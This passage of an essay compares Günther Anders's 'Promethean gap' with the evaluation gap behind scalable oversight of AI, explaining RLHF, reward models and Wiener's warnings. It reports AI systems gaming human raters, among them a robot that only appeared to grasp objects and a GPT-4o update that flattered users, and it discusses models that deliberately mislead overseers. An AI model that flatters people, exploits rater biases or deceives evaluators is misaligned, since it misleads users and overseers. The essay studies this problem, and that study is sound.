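# The Promethean gap and the gap between AI outputs and human evaluation

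## The two claims and what would make them one problem

In 1956 the philosopher Günther Anders argued that human beings had become able to make more than they could imagine, feel or answer for. He called this difference the Promethean gap, in German *prometheisches Gefälle*. (*Gefälle* means slope or gradient, and some writers in English prefer "Promethean gradient".) Since the 2010s, machine learning researchers have worked on a difficulty that sounds similar: what AI systems can produce may exceed what their human overseers can reliably judge. This difference is the evaluation gap, and methods meant to keep supervision reliable despite it are called scalable oversight. In both claims, the power to produce grows and a human capacity does not grow with it. That similarity alone doesn't show whether they describe one problem, two problems that make each other worse, or two problems that share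 only a metaphor.

### Anders and his Prometheus

Anders (1902–1992) came from a German-Jewish family named Stern; "Anders", which means "different", began as a pen name. He wrote his doctorate under the philosopher Edmund Husserl, studied with Martin Heidegger, and was married to Hannah Arendt from 1929 to 1937. In 1933 he fled to Paris, and from 1936 he spent fourteen years in the United States, where he lived on odd jobs, including work in a factory and a Hollywood costume store. He never became a professor. He settled in Vienna in 1950 and there, as Dawsey recounts in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), became known as a critic of mechanization and an opponent of nuclear weapons. By his own later account, which the website Aphelis summarizes, the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 left him in a stupor, and he could not write about it for several years. His main book, *Die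 Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out in 1956, with a second volume in 1980. A full English translation of the first volume, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared only in 2025.

The Promethean gap is named after Prometheus, the Titan who steals fire from Olympus and gives it to human beings in Hesiod's *Theogony*, for which Zeus chains him to a rock. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, reads Anders's use of the story as an allegory of technology that people created to escape scarcity and that then released new powers of destruction. Dawsey instead emphasizes that Anders's Prometheus, unlike the hero Goethe and Shelley admired, is a tragic figure, partly divine and partly human, whose two sides do not match. This divided figure is more useful for a comparison with AI, because the gap concerns a maker whose other capacities are too small for its own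 power. A gift can turn out badly even when its makers understand perfectly well what they are doing.

Anders claimed that people can now make and do things whose effects they cannot adequately imagine, feel or take responsibility for. He called human capacities such as making, imagining and feeling "faculties", and argued that the faculty of making keeps growing while the others stay roughly where they were, so the distance between them widens. His chief example was the hydrogen bomb.

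### How human ratings train an AI model

The literature on oversight grew out of the practical problem of how engineers tell a learning program what they want. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. Someone has to supply a formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A person can see whether the egg came out well but cannot easily define that using the robot's sensor readings.

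Their solution was to learn the formula from human choices. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score clips consistently with the choices so far. The program trains to raise its predicted scores, the person compares new clips, and the cycle repeats. The person gives feedback on less than 1% of what the program does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain account of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such choices. Making the choices took a person less than an hour, while the robot had roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

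The formula that connects scores to choices resembles the one behind chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the predicted scores of two clips, then

P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

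The procedure became a standard way to train chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, engineers train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Next, they collect human comparisons of the model's answers and fit a reward model to them, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its behaviour after the first stage. Without this penalty, the language model may find answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

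Nothing in these stages directly checks whether an answer is true or a program correct. The reward model is fitted to predict what raters will prefer, so it learns the mistakes they share along with their other preferences. Suppose that raters pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 73% of the time. The reward model will then score the wrong answer about one point higher, and more ratings of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. A language model trained to raise its score then learns to give fluent wrong answers. Random slips do less damage, because they favour neither side and tend to cancel over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, but no such allowance removes a shared bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, lists preferences for fluent wrong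 answers and for longer answers among the common errors in rating data.

The 2017 work already contained an example. A robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the person watching to be grasping it. OpenAI reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the raters estimate depth.

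Harder training can widen the error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the score from the learned reward keeps rising while the score from a "gold" reward model, a stand-in for what people want, first rises and then falls.

The ratings may also be less reliable than the method assumes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts; 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In another experiment, Wu deliberately corrupted the labels. Between a sixth and a third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal lost half its strength, which suggests the method tolerates noise. But the standard accuracy measure hardly changed as more labels were corrupted. With half the labels corrupted, choosing the highest-scoring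 of several answers did no better than choosing at random, although the scores kept going up.

Commercial training has produced errors of this kind too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The update combined several changes, so it remains uncertain how much the clicks contributed. People were capable of assessing the answers, but users rated what they liked, which was a poor guide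 to what was good for them.

### Two meanings of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five research problems. The designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of checking it, but the check is "too expensive" to run often. For a robot that cleans an office, the real standard might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these give the robot a reason to hide the mess. The paper discusses ways to make better use of limited inspection time. In one, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and learns which more readily available signals predict it. The paper treats the verdict from a full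 inspection as correct.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They borrow an illustration in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with much outdated and mistaken material, and the group is not allowed to consult clinicians or the medical literature. More time with the model might help them but wouldn't guarantee a correct verdict. Bowman and colleagues also include models that intentionally mislead their overseers, which makes even close inspection less trustworthy. They test ordinary conversation with an unreliable assistant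 as a first method of oversight and discuss others, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides.

The definition therefore shifted from scarce human attention in 2016 to human inability in 2022. The change is easy to miss because Bowman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the idea. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for needing scalable oversight, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour.

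Whether a scarcity of expert time or an inability to understand the output will become a problem first is an open question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares the two definitions and argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any single output exceeds expert understanding. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. That figure supports the claim about volume but doesn't show how much of the code an expert with enough time could follow. The line between scarcity and inability is also blurred, because an engineer who could master a program in a month but has only one afternoon is, for that afternoon, much like someone who could never master it. The evaluation gap includes both conditions if "can reliably judge" means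 "can judge in the time available", and only inability if it means "can judge at all".

### Five questions for the comparison

A test of whether the two gaps are one problem has to come from outside both literatures. Anders died in 1992, before research on scalable oversight began, and the papers that defined scalable oversight were written to find engineering methods. Five questions can serve as the test. They rely on a distinction between a system's output, such as a proof, a program or a plan, and its effect, which is what happens in the world when someone uses that output.

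1. Which human capacity falls short? The candidates include imagining, feeling, taking responsibility, understanding and judging whether something is correct. These can come apart in one person. An engineer may find the flaw in a bridge design without ever picturing the people who would be on the bridge when it fell.

2. Does the capacity fall short of the output or of the effect? A chemist can confirm that a drug has exactly the intended structure and still know little about what ten years of prescriptions will do. It also happens that the effect is plain, because the patients recover, while nobody can explain how the drug works.

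3. Why does it fall short? People may lack time or training. The division of labour may keep the whole out of everyone's view, or the system may conceal something. The limit may also lie in human nature. The cause largely decides whether a shortfall will grow, and whether education or money could shrink it.

4. Can helpers or machines make up the shortfall? People routinely hand over parts of a judgment, to a microscope, an accountant or a second reader, and remain in charge of the result. Whether they can hand over imagination, remorse or responsibility on the same terms is much less obvious.

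5. How does failure show itself? It may appear as an error that someone later finds, or as harm that nobody intended. It may also take the form of calm where alarm would be fitting, with no error anywhere in the work. Failures that leave a countable error are open to experiment in a way that a missing feeling is not, or not so directly.

The answers should not count equally. Cause and remedy matter most, because two shortfalls can look the same and need different treatment. If the gaps share both, differences in their symptoms are a weak reason to call them two problems. If they don't, they may still be linked. Someone who cannot tell what a program does will struggle to foresee its effects, and someone who cannot picture the effects may see little reason to check the program. The resemblance is just a metaphor only if neither gap influences the other in this way. Scalable oversight also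 has two definitions, one concerning scarce attention and the other inability, so the questions apply to each separately, and each may relate differently to what Anders described.

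## Günther Anders on making more than we can imagine

Anders developed the idea of the Promethean gap to explain why people feared the hydrogen bomb so little. By the mid-1950s the bomb had made it possible to end human life altogether, and newspapers had printed Einstein's warning of general annihilation. Yet in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) wrote that the bomb caused less fear than a flu epidemic would have. He thought he was living in an age of inability to fear, although people in Vienna, Paris and New York liked to call it the age of anxiety. He named this condition blindness to the apocalypse. In the last of the book's four essays he looked for its causes, and he considered the gap the chief one.

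### Four gaps and a deliberate exaggeration

The book's introduction distinguishes four forms of the gap.

- Making and imagining. People can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot adequately picture what it would do.
- Doing and feeling. People can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn them or feel remorse. In Christopher John Müller's 2025 translation, which Dawsey quotes, feeling "limps behind our deed".
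- Knowledge and conscience. The introduction gives no example, but the later account of factory work supplies one: people who may well know what they are helping to produce and feel no need to judge it.
- Device and body. The human body does not fit the machines that people have built, and it lags furthest behind of all. The book's first essay deals with the shame people feel before devices more perfect than themselves.

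In each pair, one capacity lags behind the other. Anders credited Marxists with having already noticed one such lag, between a society's economic relations and its ideas, but he regarded it as one case of a much wider phenomenon.

Anders did not conclude that people ought to keep up with their devices. Perhaps, he wrote, the devices change too fast and people have built a world too big for their imagination, emotions and sense of responsibility. He compared people to stage designers of their own history who are free to build almost any set, but who must also act on it and soon reach fixed limits in how far they can change to suit it. Kant had examined the limits of reason, and Anders wanted philosophy to examine the limits of every other faculty.

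He also warned readers that he exaggerated, and defended it as a method. He argued that some things can't be known unless they are enlarged, which is why we use microscopes and telescopes. The changes he wanted to describe were hard to see because people's inner lives had fallen behind their products, so new ways of feeling were half-formed or had failed to form at all. He described them as if they were complete to make them recognisable. The comparison with a microscope is somewhat too generous to his method. A microscope magnifies by a known factor, and its user can check it on objects of known size, whereas a reader of Anders can't tell how much of "no fear at all" is exaggeration. He himself mentions alarm among scientists and organised mass protests against atomic weapons. It is therefore safest to read his claims as describing a direction of change.

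### How the faculties come apart

Anders makes his main argument in section 12 of the essay on the bomb. He argues that each faculty, including thinking and taking responsibility, has its own capacity, beyond which it stops working or stops registering any further increase. In his example, people can plan and carry out the destruction of a large city without difficulty. When they try to picture the result, they get only an indistinct image of smoke, blood and rubble, but even this is much more than they can feel or take responsibility for.

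In a formula he went on using for years, Anders wrote that people can murder thousands, picture perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. The figures are not measurements, and they vary. Two pages later, the thousands become tens of thousands. In his *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, a newspaper text whose German original Aphelis dates to July 1957, they become a hundred thousand. Anders gave his *Theses for the Atomic Age* to students after a seminar he taught in Berlin in February 1959, and a Mexican journal has reissued it as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019). In that version, people can picture only one of the dead. In all these versions, people can kill far more than they can picture, and can mourn or repent of no more than they can picture. Psychologists later tested a related idea under the name psychic numbing.

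Faculties also differ in elasticity, or how far they can stretch. According to Anders, what people can make and think expands without limit, what they can imagine expands much less, and feeling seems almost rigid. He suspected that this was only another way of stating the difference in capacity, but unequal capacities alone would give a gap of constant width. The gap widens only because one side can grow much more than the other.

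On this account, thinking belongs with making among the capacities that grow. This makes it awkward to read the evaluation gap into Anders, because the overseer of an AI system falls short in thinking, or in time to think. One could answer that he meant what humanity as a whole can think, which has expanded, and that one person's understanding may lag behind it as badly as one person's grief does. The section does not settle the matter, but its examples all concern what people can picture, feel or answer for, not calculations they cannot follow.

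Anders himself raised an obvious objection, that the gap may be only the long-familiar difference between abstract thought, which ranges widely because it leaves out particulars, and perception, which is confined to a narrow field. He replied that destroying a city, which people can do, is not an act of abstraction, and that imagining that destruction, which they fail to do, is not an act of perception. In the Theses he went further and ranked imagination above perception as a guide to the truth, because modern deeds reach far beyond what the senses can take in.

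The reply partly succeeds. One side of the gap is a deed with victims, so the gap cannot be merely a contrast between two ways of knowing. But the old distinction may still best explain why imagination fails at large numbers, because picturing something requires particulars, and nobody can supply a hundred thousand of them. Anders allowed that the two differences were related. He thought a full theory of the gap would explain abstraction, rather than abstraction explaining the gap, but he did not work out that theory.

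Anders did not consider unequal faculties a defect. He supposed that equal ones might even be a biological disadvantage, since each has its own task in life. The problem he saw was that the differences can grow so large that the faculties, in his phrase, lose sight of each other and no longer deal with the same object. As an example, he cited a bomber pilot who, when asked what he had thought about in flight, named the $175 he still owed on a refrigerator.

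Older accounts of the divided self described a struggle between spirit and flesh or between duty and inclination. Even when the struggle was bitter, the two sides were in contact, and a single person suffered it. Anders found the new division worse because it is peaceful. A man could work in an extermination camp and be a good father to his children without either half of his life disturbing the other. The failure shows up as calm where alarm would be fitting, and the person notices nothing wrong.

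In the Theses, Anders sums up the argument by calling people today inverted utopians, because they cannot imagine what they are producing, whereas ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine. The reversal is also historical, since he recalls in the Commandments that earlier generations took it for granted that imagination goes beyond reality.

The Theses also explain how the gap does harm. Imagination and feeling normally restrain people, because someone who pictures a victim may hesitate. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too small to produce a reaction, and Anders added the term "supraliminal" for a stimulus that is too large to produce one. The greater the effect of a deed, the weaker the restraint, so it is incomparably easier to kill a hundred thousand people by pressing a button than to kill one person.

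Anders never separated two different claims about feeling. One is that feeling has a ceiling, so a hundred thousand deaths move people no more than ten do. The other is that feeling shrinks as the deed grows, so a hundred thousand deaths move them less. An experiment should find different results depending on which claim is true. The passage on capacity in section 12 supports only the ceiling. The supraliminal and a sentence in section 13, in which fear and remorse shrink in proportion to the growth of people's deeds, both require more than a ceiling.

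### Knowing, grasping and the missing experts

Anders held that the gap is the same whichever two faculties one compares, but he gave particular weight to the gap between knowing and grasping (*Wissen* and *Begreifen*). People undeniably know what an atomic war would do, he argued, but they only know it, and he placed this kind of knowledge much closer to ignorance than to understanding. It can even protect them from having to know more, as when they call out "I know, I know!" and then carry on as before. He wrote that people should be troubled by how little they imagine and feel compared with what they already know and can make, rather than by Faust's complaint that human beings are neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

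Anders's most provocative conclusion from this was that the power to end the world lies in incompetent hands, because nobody is competent. Some people know far more about the bomb than others, but none of them takes it in fully, whether president, supreme commander, infantryman or miner. The gap exists "irrespective of personal status and differences in rank", in Müller's translation as Dawsey quotes it.

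In the Commandments, Anders turned this into an attack on what he called the competence craze. The division of labour has taught people that every problem belongs to a specialist field in which outsiders may not meddle. He described how "I am not permitted to" becomes "I do not have to" and finally "I do not need to". People leave the bomb to politicians and generals, and because they do not have to decide, they do not feel afraid either. Anders argued instead that everyone has the same right and duty to raise a warning. In the Theses, he criticised the philosopher Karl Jaspers for supposing that top political and military leaders could imagine the danger any better than other people.

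"Competent" has an unusual meaning here. Anders did not dispute that a physicist can calculate how far radiation will spread and a miner cannot. He claimed that such expertise does not provide what the decision requires. One can doubt this, because an official who feels nothing may still read an estimate of a hundred thousand dead and reject the plan for that reason alone. Anders would have to answer that such numbers seldom change what people do, since people who know something without feeling it go on living as if they did not know. This claim about how people behave is plausible, but he supported it with anecdotes.

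Anders's problem also differs from the overseer's because it concerns grasping rather than knowing. An overseer who cannot tell whether a program is correct lacks a fact, which a better expert or test might supply. More facts about the bomb would not close the gap Anders described, since its makers could establish that it worked and newspapers had reported its likely consequences.

### Progress, work and what concerns us

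Anders saw the gap as part of being human. He also gave historical causes to explain why people in the 1950s were blind when, he thought, their ancestors would not have been.

One was belief in progress. For several generations Europeans had thought of history as automatic and endless improvement, in which anything bad was just not yet better. Anders argued that a person who thinks like this cannot take in the idea of a bad end, because he believes that nothing stays bad and that history never ends. Even death had to seem pleasant or useful. American cemeteries advertised themselves like holiday resorts, and Darwinists described death as a sieve that lets weaker life fall through and so helps the stronger to prevail.

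Many Europeans gave up their belief in progress after 1945, but it still shaped their attitude to the future. Attitudes change more slowly than opinions, and this lag is itself a small Promethean gap. Christians who expected the Last Judgement had at least learned to fear something beyond all measure. Anders was not proposing to bring back the fear of hell, but he presumed that no generation before the eighteenth century would have been so badly prepared for the fear that was now due. The conjecture is hard to test. It also has a weakness, because people feared hell as a judgement from outside, and it isn't obvious that they would have feared something of their own making in the same way.

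The other cause was modern work. Most people, in factories and offices, no longer act in the full sense. They take part in an operation they cannot see as a whole, for a purpose someone else has set. Anders called this activity "medial", meaning neither properly active nor properly passive. In such work conscientiousness replaces conscience, so a good employee does the task carefully and does not ask what it is for. Anyone who refused because the product was immoral would look like a fool. People consider work respectable whatever it produces, regard the product as morally neutral, and do not suppose that a disgraceful product could taint those who helped make it.

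Anders used this to explain why many defendants at the trials for crimes against humanity had baffled observers by seeming hurt, or even indignant, that the court held them personally responsible. They believed they had only taken part. An employee of an extermination camp had, as Anders put it, not acted but worked. Anders insisted that this was no excuse, and noted that only chance had kept these men from killing him too. He argued that they had behaved as their workplaces had taught them to, and that the same workplaces still existed everywhere, "gleich ob in Detroit, Wuppertal oder Stalingrad" (whether in Detroit, Wuppertal or Stalingrad).

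Medial work leads to blindness in several ways. Someone who repeats the same step until his shift ends never sees a product finished. He has no goal ahead of him and so, Anders thought, no real sense of a future that could be cut off. He also expects things to go on without his having to answer for them. And because he regards every product as neutral, he finds it silly to suggest that one might be absolutely immoral.

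Between these two causes Anders placed perhaps the most useful principle in the essay, that what I cannot do anything about does not concern me. People take in what concerns them, and something they have no say in soon stops concerning them unless they expressly resist. He applied this to Germans under Hitler. He thought it was wrong to ask whether thousands of them knew about the killing installations. They probably did know, he argued, but had not taken it in, because doing anything about it was out of the question from the start.

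This reverses the direction of the earlier argument. In the Theses, a failure of imagination removes the restraint on action. Here, a lack of power to act weakens people's understanding, and each problem can make the other worse. The principle would apply equally to a safety inspector who has no authority to stop what he inspects. It also implies that giving people a say would be a partial remedy, one that doesn't depend on stretching the emotions.

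### Training the moral imagination

Anders himself chose a different remedy. In section 13, he calls training the moral imagination the decisive moral task of the time. People should try to widen their imagination and feeling to match the size of their products and of the harm they can do. They should also widen their sense of time, since present deeds affect people who are not yet born. Anders wrote, "Wir werfen weiter, als wir Kurzsichtige sehen können" (we throw further than we short-sighted people can see).

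Anders admitted that expanding our capacity to feel might be impossible, and that if this capacity is rigid, the situation is hopeless. But he argued that a moralist may not simply assume it is rigid, because the assumption might come from laziness or from an unexamined theory of feeling. Only an attempt can settle the question, and the moralist must at least demand one of himself. Anders spoke of moral stretching exercises and compared them with the practices by which mystics tried to reach regions otherwise closed to them, though here the object is something humans have built. He said little about the exercises themselves. One begins by repeating to oneself what one has so far failed to imagine, as if calling across a gulf to one's own lazy feelings. He said nobody can put into words what happens after that.

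The demand also resembles the "human engineering" Anders had attacked earlier in the book, which reshapes people to suit machines. He conceded the likeness and explained the difference with the German verb *einholen*, which means both to catch up with something and to haul in a line that one has thrown out. He wanted people to catch up with their devices in order to pull them back, not to conform to them.

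In an appendix on the plasticity of feelings, Anders argues that the exercise is less outlandish than it sounds. He says that feelings change over history, though slowly, and that people have often set out to produce new ones. Every founder of a religion did so, as did National Socialist propaganda on a colossal scale. His main example is a symphony by Anton Bruckner. While it lasts, the listener takes in something far larger than everyday life and feels on a scale he could not reach unaided. Because a human being composed it, the symphony is in a sense a device people have made to enlarge their own souls.

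The appendix somewhat weakens section 12, where feeling looked almost rigid. It also suggests that an artefact can help make up a shortfall in feeling, which bears directly on whether helpers or machines can do so. But the symphony example proves less than Anders needed. It involves an hour of listening and no victims, and the appendix does not show that the enlarged feeling lasts or that it extends to the inhabitants of a bombed city. Anders recognised part of this difficulty and remarked that it was no accident that his evidence came from art.

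In his later texts the exercise became more practical. The Commandments tell readers to have the courage to be afraid and to force themselves to feel a fear as large as the danger. In the Theses, Anders wrote that people should feel this fear even if others ridicule them as cowards, that it should drive them into the streets rather than under the bed, and that it should be a fear for everyone, including future generations. He expected people to fail at this again and again, but he thought failing would still make them wary of starting anything whose effects exceed their capacity for fear. This position is more modest than his 1956 one. A person who cannot widen his imagination can still learn its limits and treat them as a reason to hold back.

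Anders also argued that people should have only those things whose built-in maxims, or principles of action, they could adopt as their own. He was extending a test from Kant, who had asked people to consider whether the maxim they act on could hold as a general law. Anders applied the test to things because a device embodies a way of treating people, whatever its owner intends. He remarked in the Commandments that a high official in the atomic field who searched his conscience in the traditional manner would hardly find anything particularly evil, so he would have to examine his instruments.

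### Dawsey's criticism

Dawsey, who has studied Anders for years and considers him indispensable, published the sharpest recent criticism of this account in the socialist magazine *Against the Current*. He argues that Anders replaces class with the Promethean gap. Because Anders treats the gap as a universal failure rooted in the human constitution, the antagonism between workers and capitalists disappears. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish "a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one", and he believed workers learned conformity in the factory, where many Marxists believed they learned solidarity. Dawsey asks what became of competition, the accumulation of capital and the pursuit of profit, which shape the technology that people build, and who, on this view, would resist the rule of machines. He suspects Anders of fetishizing technology by attributing to machines what social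 relations cause.

Anders partly answers this charge in the 1956 book, where he took back his own loose use of "we". The editors of the Spanish Theses quote the passage, in which Anders calls it absurd to claim that most of humanity wanted, planned or made the bomb. He adds that the claim is dangerous, because phrases such as "the suicide of humanity" give an excellent alibi to the people who actually control the bomb's manufacture and use. In his account everyone shares the incapacity, but people without that control become guilty only if they fail to open the eyes of those who do not yet see.

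Anders also lists property relations among the reasons so many things fail to concern people, alongside the division of labour, pressure on opinion and political force. In deliberate analogy to Marx, he says that the worker does not even own the picture of what he is working towards. Van Munster and Sylvest, in *Anders and the Thermonuclear Condition*, read him as trying to update Marxist thinking for an age of technology rather than abandon it. Stalingrad is also relevant, because if Soviet factories produced the same medial worker and the Soviet state the same bomb, private ownership cannot be a necessary condition for either. A Marxist might reply that the Soviet Union copied capitalist methods of work and armed itself against capitalist rivals, but would then be conceding that a change of owner is not enough.

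Dawsey's questions remain valid on two points. Anders's whole argument depends on our power to make things growing faster than everything else, yet he hardly explains why it grows. He mentions a ceaseless compulsion to produce new things, and devices that create a need for further devices, without asking who profits from either. Competition between firms and between states would be an obvious explanation, but he does not offer it.

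In the essay's closing pages, Anders proposes that individuals resist by swearing in public, like conscientious objectors, never to work on anything connected with the bomb, however indirectly. The oath should spread until those who refuse it count as strike-breakers in humanity's struggle for survival. But in the same essay he describes people whose working lives have trained them to take part in whatever is going on, and he calls it an impossible demand that they conform at work and follow their conscience elsewhere. He does not explain where the people willing to swear would come from.

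Anders therefore gave two explanations for why people fail to grasp what they make. One is that human imagination and feeling are too limited, and the other is that people stop taking in whatever they have no say over. The president tests the second explanation because he has more say over the bomb than anyone. If he grasps it no better than the miner, as Anders asserted, then having no say cannot be the whole cause, and a socialist reorganisation of work would leave part of the gap open. But Anders offered no evidence about presidents, so Dawsey can still hold that much of what looks like a limit of human nature comes from how people work and who owns the results.

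## Anders and Wiener on computing machines, and later readers on AI

Computing machines are a better model for the overseer's problem than the hydrogen bomb, because the physicists who built the bomb could establish that it worked. Such machines already appear in Anders's 1956 book. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning about machines that learn, and an engineer at IBM replied to him. If either Anders or Wiener was writing about people who cannot judge what a machine produces, the evaluation gap was described decades before machine learning researchers took it up.

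### General MacArthur and the "electric brain"

Anders's first essay, on the shame people feel before devices more perfect than themselves, includes a story about General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. Anders calls it an open secret that MacArthur proposed measures early in the Korean War that might have set off a third world war. In his telling, the people who took the decision away from MacArthur gave it to a computer, an "Electric Brain", instead of making it themselves or giving it to someone with better political or moral judgement. Anders remarks that the last word was supposed to be objective, and that only statements made by objects now counted as objective. According to Anders, they took the decision from MacArthur because his brain was only human, not because they had any special reason to distrust his intelligence.

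The operators then "fed" the machine data about the American and the enemy economy. Anders first says they fed it everything, then corrects himself, because such a machine works from a point of view that somebody has fixed beforehand, and this one could take in only quantities. Whether the war would be profitable was a suitable question, but deaths and devastated countries could be entered only as profit or loss. Nobody asked the machine whether the war would be just, and Anders jokes that the question would have given it an electric blockage of the bowels. He blames an attitude he associates with the philosophical movement of logical empiricism, which in his account dismissed any question without an unambiguous answer as meaningless.

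Anders argues that people lose the competence to decide their own problems, because their ability to calculate is negligible compared with the machine's, and that problems nobody can calculate are no longer considered. His German contains a pun, since *unzurechnungsfähig* (not responsible for one's actions) contains the verb *rechnen* (to calculate). In his view, people who calculate worse than their machine declare themselves unfit to answer for what they do.

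After a few seconds the computer answered that the war would be a loss, even a catastrophe, for the American economy. Anders grants that this was great luck, perhaps for the whole human race, and that the answer happened to be more humane than MacArthur's proposal. He still calls the episode the most momentous defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had put such a question to a thing and waited for its answer. Approval would have been no better for MacArthur, who would then have acted only with the machine's permission.

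In the story's sequel, General MacArthur becomes the head of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that MacArthur wanted revenge and could get it only where he gave orders to machines, but warns that this may be what he calls "Philosophy Fiction" rather than fact. In an endnote, Anders jokingly adds that MacArthur would have discovered that nobody can run a company without the verdicts of the machines he had come to humiliate.

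Parts of this story are true. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China, and President Truman removed him from command in April 1951. He later became chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and the UNIVAC computer. But the usual explanation of his dismissal is that he had publicly opposed the president's policy of keeping the war limited, and it doesn't involve a computer. Anders gives no source for the computer's part in the affair in his text or endnotes, and he warns about fiction only when he turns to the general's motives for going into business. The story can still serve as a thought experiment, but it is not evidence that a machine ever decided a question of war.

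Read this way, the first loss resembles the evaluation gap, because officials who calculate far worse than a machine cannot redo its sum. But Anders never asks whether the sum was right, and he thinks a right answer is as humiliating as a wrong one. A method of certifying every answer the machine gave would close the evaluation gap, but it would not address Anders's complaint.

The second loss more closely resembles a problem in the research on oversight. As with the cleaning robot that learns from visible dirt, a measurable substitute replaces the real standard. But the people in Anders's story were able to notice what the substitute left out. Anders lists the omissions himself, which required no technical knowledge. The officials gave up a judgement they could have made because they assumed that anything the machine couldn't handle was not part of the question.

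That is also why he saw some hope. He wrote that anyone who realises that thousands of people, perhaps including himself, owe their lives to a device's "no" might want to sink into the ground with shame. This second shame would be at humanity's readiness to feel inferior to its machines, and in an endnote he calls it perhaps the first corrective to the shame of feeling inferior.

### More data than anyone can use

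Anders took up computers again in the introduction, dated 1979, to *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II* (1980). He wrote that in one second a computer now gets through a thousand times as much data as a thousand workers could handle, or put to use, in a thousand hours. That equals a billion hours of one person's work every second, but like his figures for the dead, it isn't a measurement. The English versions of the passage differ. A translation made from the Spanish edition has the computers "process" the data, while Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, an essay from a symposium on Anders, has them "produce" it. A comparison with AI shouldn't rest on the word "produce" alone, although it fits better because it concerns output.

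Anders used the example to restate the Promethean gap in two further ways. In 1956 he had described it as the gap between the most that people can produce and the most that they can imagine. Now, he wrote, it also lies between what they produce and what they can use, and between what they produce and what they can need. The surrounding argument is about industry, which in his view follows the rule that whatever can be made must be made. The results include computers and weapons that could destroy humanity many times over. He calls such products "odradeks", a word he borrows from Kafka for objects that have no reason to exist. People then search desperately, he says, for questions to fit the answers they already have, and make still more products to help with the search. Anders compares them to a condemned man in *The Thousand and One Nights* who will be spared if he can eat a hundred loaves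 of bread, except that people today have set the loaves in front of themselves.

The new versions change more than the example. Anders wanted people to stretch their imagination and feeling until these capacities matched their products. A need is not a capacity of that kind, and he did not want it stretched. Earlier in the same introduction, he mocks advertising as an industry that manufactures hunger so that production can go on, and suggests that an honest prayer would ask for daily hunger instead of daily bread. Applying his 1956 remedy to the 1980 gap would therefore mean stretching people's needs to match production, which is what he criticizes advertising for doing. In his preface, Anders nevertheless calls his texts variations on one theme, the unequal capacity of our faculties. That description loosely fits the gap between producing and using, but it hardly fits the gap between producing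 and needing.

The version about use is the closest Anders came to the evaluation gap in its first sense, in which human attention is scarce. Someone has to read a result before using it responsibly, and nobody can read everything a computer produces in a second. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield have a similar worry about the volume of AI output. But Anders's surplus data lie unused, whereas the evaluation gap is dangerous when people use output that nobody has judged. Unchecked code that runs a hospital's records, for example, puts patients at risk. Anders also complained that nobody had wanted the data, not that they might be wrong.

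### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on the dangers of automation, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from this belief, that a machine must always remain open to human correction.

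His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of program gives each feature of a position a fixed weight. Features include the pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining ones can move. Each possible move then gets a score, in the simplest case

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

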